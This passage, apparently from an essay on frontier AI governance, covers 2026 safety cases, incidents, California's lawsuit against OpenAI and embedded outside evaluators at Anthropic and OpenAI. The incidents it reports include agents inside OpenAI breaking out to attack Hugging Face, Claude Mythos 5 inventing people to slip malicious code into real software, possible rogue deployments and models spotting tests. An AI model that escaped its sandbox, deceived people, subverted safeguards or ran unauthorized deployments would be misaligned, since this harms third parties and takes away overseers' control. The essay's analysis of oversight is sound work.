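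OpenAI published this finding in its system card and released the model anyway. Its Safety Advisory Group had recommended the release on the basis of an internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership had agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary of that report has much of what a safety case needs, including specific threats, a safeguard for each and the known weaknesses, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed the institute's result against its own more favourable ones. The conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is OpenAI's judgement, which no outside reviewer had the power to reject.

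### Whether the incidents changed the published claims

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in OpenAI's public argument, which didn't cover agents working inside the company without the safeguards on its released models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on the models it had released at the time would have prevented the attack, so the attack didn't clearly contradict the company's claims about its products. OpenAI then changed how it runs research and used the incident to build the test in which Astra left a planted target alone.

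OpenAI also revised its claims about Astra on 9 September, six days after the release. It added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It also explained more fully which tests it had written after training Astra, and how the planted-target test related to the training. Maintaining a safety case should include corrections like these, but they would have been more useful before the launch because they concern how strong the main evidence for releasing the model was.

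The Mythos 5 incident bore more directly on an argument in Anthropic's August risk report that the kinds of misalignment the company already knew about would do little harm even if nothing stopped them. The incident doesn't refute the separate claim that the model has no concealed long-term goal, since Mythos 5 hadn't hidden one from the testers. But a model that invents people to get malicious code into real software could do considerable harm without any secret plan. Anthropic could fairly answer that its cyber safeguards were off, but that supports its claim about the safeguards, not its claim that the behaviour would do little harm without them.

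Anthropic had published that report before reviewing the institute's records, and it assessed the incident separately two months later. A safety engineer would also want Anthropic to identify which of the eight claims in the August argument the incident had weakened, and to say whether the "low" risk rating still held. Under the company's schedule, the next full report could come as late as February 2027.

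Both companies may also have revised their confidential Model Reports, as the EU Code can require after a serious incident, but outsiders can't check.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges deceptive safety claims.

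California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Attorney General Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer.

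These are allegations, and later improvements don't settle whether the earlier precautions were adequate. OpenAI can cite its framework as proof that it took the danger seriously, while the state can use it to show that OpenAI had described the risk of models escaping their sandboxes more than a year before it happened. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether the safeguards in July were good enough, a judgement that no independent reviewer had to make before the agents started work.

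## Outside testing, from voluntary access in 2023 to resident evaluators in late 2026

By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders had been testing the company's models for more than three years, but none of them could make OpenAI stop an experiment or hold back a model.

"External testing" can mean that an outsider tests a model, reviews the developer's argument that the model is safe, or has the power to stop its release. AI companies have allowed a lot of testing since 2023 and some review since late 2025, but they haven't voluntarily given any outsider the power to stop a release.

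### Access to the models

METR published its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its first policy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from then until September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. METR did the other three, which covered Chinese models, without any company's involvement. The list has no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first frameworks.

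METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models. It later had to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the companies, explaining that its early work was done under non-disclosure agreements and that it hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation.

Access then improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It was working with the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, outsiders tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says such tests supplement those it runs under its Preparedness Framework.

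When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also provided a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR rightly disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still couldn't know what an unapproved version would have contained.

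Testers often have little time as well. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release in September, whereas the EU Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence however good the tester is.

More time with the finished model wouldn't let outside testers catch every danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers arise inside the company long before a release, for example if a model tries to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo hoped to become a resident evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument. The attack came from agents working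 inside OpenAI, and no test just before release could have caught it.

A company can also refuse outside testing. In September 2026, a month after the AI Security Institute disclosed what Claude Mythos 5 had done in its tests, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The institute had no power to require the submission.

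### Reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In October 2025 METR published the first outside review of an Anthropic risk report, the pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic showed METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. But it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that the process wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

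METR's next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that the model's awareness of tests weakened the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. METR had identified the weak step in the argument. Some misbehaviour had gone undetected, including the January break-in by an early version of the model. Anthropic didn't learn of the break-in until August.

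A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's description of the system would probably have missed them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, so the risk from it or any weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument depended mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete and on what it had seen of Opus 4.6's abilities since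 the model's release.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so outside review can improve a safety argument. But under a safety case regime, the developer has to justify its conclusion, and the regulator doesn't have to improve the argument for it. A British inspector could have sent the document back and refused permission in the meantime. When METR published its criticism, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

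Another dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In a report published in August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the ways to cross the automated research threshold in Anthropic's policy.

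Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. The agents couldn't yet make such deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. It published the report in May, less than two months before the Hugging Face attack. The companies had taken part voluntarily and were not obliged by the exercise to act on the result.

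### The external review clause and the Trust

In 2024 Anthropic promised little more than to "likely" ask for outside comments before high-stakes decisions. Version 3 of its policy provides for outside reviewers, selected by the company, to review its risk reports. Version 3.2, from 29 April 2026, gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve that selection and to request a review itself. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

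This change is useful because executives can no longer choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own. The Trust can also ask for a review that executives would prefer not to have. Under the policy, risk reports should get more scrutiny once Anthropic meets the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, so the Trust's new powers may matter sooner than seemed likely in April.

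Anthropic has let METR publish criticism, including the finding that one of the company's arguments didn't support its conclusion. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and its power to ask for a review doesn't let it hold back a model until the review is finished.

### Evaluators move in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

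Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company has given six METR employees equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can remove information in certain categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms appear in Sizov (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian account of the announcement.

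OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
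|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and conversations, much as for the company's own risk staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus conversations with researchers |
| What the company may take out of reports | Certain categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

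Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its unredacted findings. But Transluce can't publish its results on such a model, even if it finds that the model is dangerous. This restriction is serious, since the July break-in began inside the company.

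Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

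OpenAI can also get extra time before assessors publish. Its protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for outside assessors, asks for time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers normally allow this, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for waiting is weaker when the finding is that a model misbehaves on its own, because its users would want to know sooner and publication is the main way an assessor can put pressure on the company.

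METR's assessment at OpenAI looks more ambitious. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire is less of an outside check, because it will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this sounds like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

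Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad the programme exists, but argues that it falls short of what Altman pledged. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, which may narrow the gap, but they haven't settled the details.

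In one respect the OpenAI pilot is closer to reviewing a safety case than anything before it. Apollo will assess four specific claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its own safety cases, and Transluce's staff will be able to read safety case documents. In 2023 OpenAI promised audits that would repeat its tests or review its methods. Now an outsider will examine whether particular steps in a safety argument are true, but none of the four assessors is assigned to judge whether the whole argument justifies a release.

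### What METR could see and what it could publish

On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced its new terms, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That covers far more than the categories in the October announcement, possibly because the work came under a separate agreement.

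Anthropic used this right extensively. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research would help others do the same.

METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving readers to guess. But it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence that another expert might have read differently. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had warned against this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop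 safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

Nuclear companies also keep secrets from the public, but this does less damage because the regulator's inspectors can read the evidence and act on it. METR's influence comes mostly from publishing, so each redaction weakens the only sanction it has.

### Bank examiners without a bank regulator

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, and METR also publishes its findings, while bank examiners normally keep their reports confidential. But METR lacks the examiners' authority. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct.

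Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

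Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a meaningful check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to avoid oversight. METR's reviews count against this, because a company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to pick an evaluator that publicly found its risk report inadequate. But METR's integrity depends on the people who work there now, and nothing in the arrangement guarantees that the next evaluator will have the same integrity.

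Money is a related problem. Anthropic has also brought in the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also has a large business helping other companies use AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Industry money doesn't by itself make an examiner dependent. Britain's nuclear industry pays for most of its regulator through fees, though a nuclear company can't take its fees to a different regulator.

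The comparison with British nuclear regulation comes out like this:

| | Resident evaluators at AI companies | British nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The state |
| Basis for their access | An agreement with the company | Law |
| When they get involved | Anywhere from training to after release | Before operation and throughout the plant's life |
| What they can do about a bad argument | Tell the company and, within limits, the public | Refuse permission or stop the activity |

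European and American laws have started to require some outside evaluation and auditing, but they don't require an independent reviewer to approve a model before release.

### Gradual growth or a company's own choice

Supporters of the voluntary approach say that competent reviewers have to exist before anyone can give them power. An Anthropic employee argued online some years ago that no third party could yet properly audit a frontier developer, and that the company was paying to help create auditors who could. The argument has some merit. Wilkinson credited honest safety cases in the offshore industry to a regulator that was both competent and independent, and an incompetent regulator with a veto could block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

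Cotra's deeper reason for patience is that the science of how people might lose control of AI is very young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Companies also rarely make structured claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. She thinks that verifying commitments and evaluating safety cases are worthwhile aims for outside groups, but that talk of "auditing" is premature given the state of the science.

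The terms of outside testing improved quickly during 2026, which also supports the gradual view. In June, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's reports and let six METR staff into its building, an arrangement nobody would have learned to run by waiting for a law.

A shortage of expertise doesn't explain most of the restrictions, however. When the Anthropic employee said that nobody could do a proper audit, someone from METR replied that audits were limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by METR's own capacity or expertise. OpenAI could let Transluce choose its own staff, or publish a finding about an internal model, without any new science. The young science is a good reason not to give evaluators a veto over every release yet, but it doesn't justify letting the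 company decide what they can look at.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier models. A company could address this without waiting for a regulator by promising to hold back a model if its resident evaluators said the safety argument was unsound, or at least to let its board decide after reading their full report. The company could later drop this voluntary promise, as Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but outsiders could see whether the company kept it.
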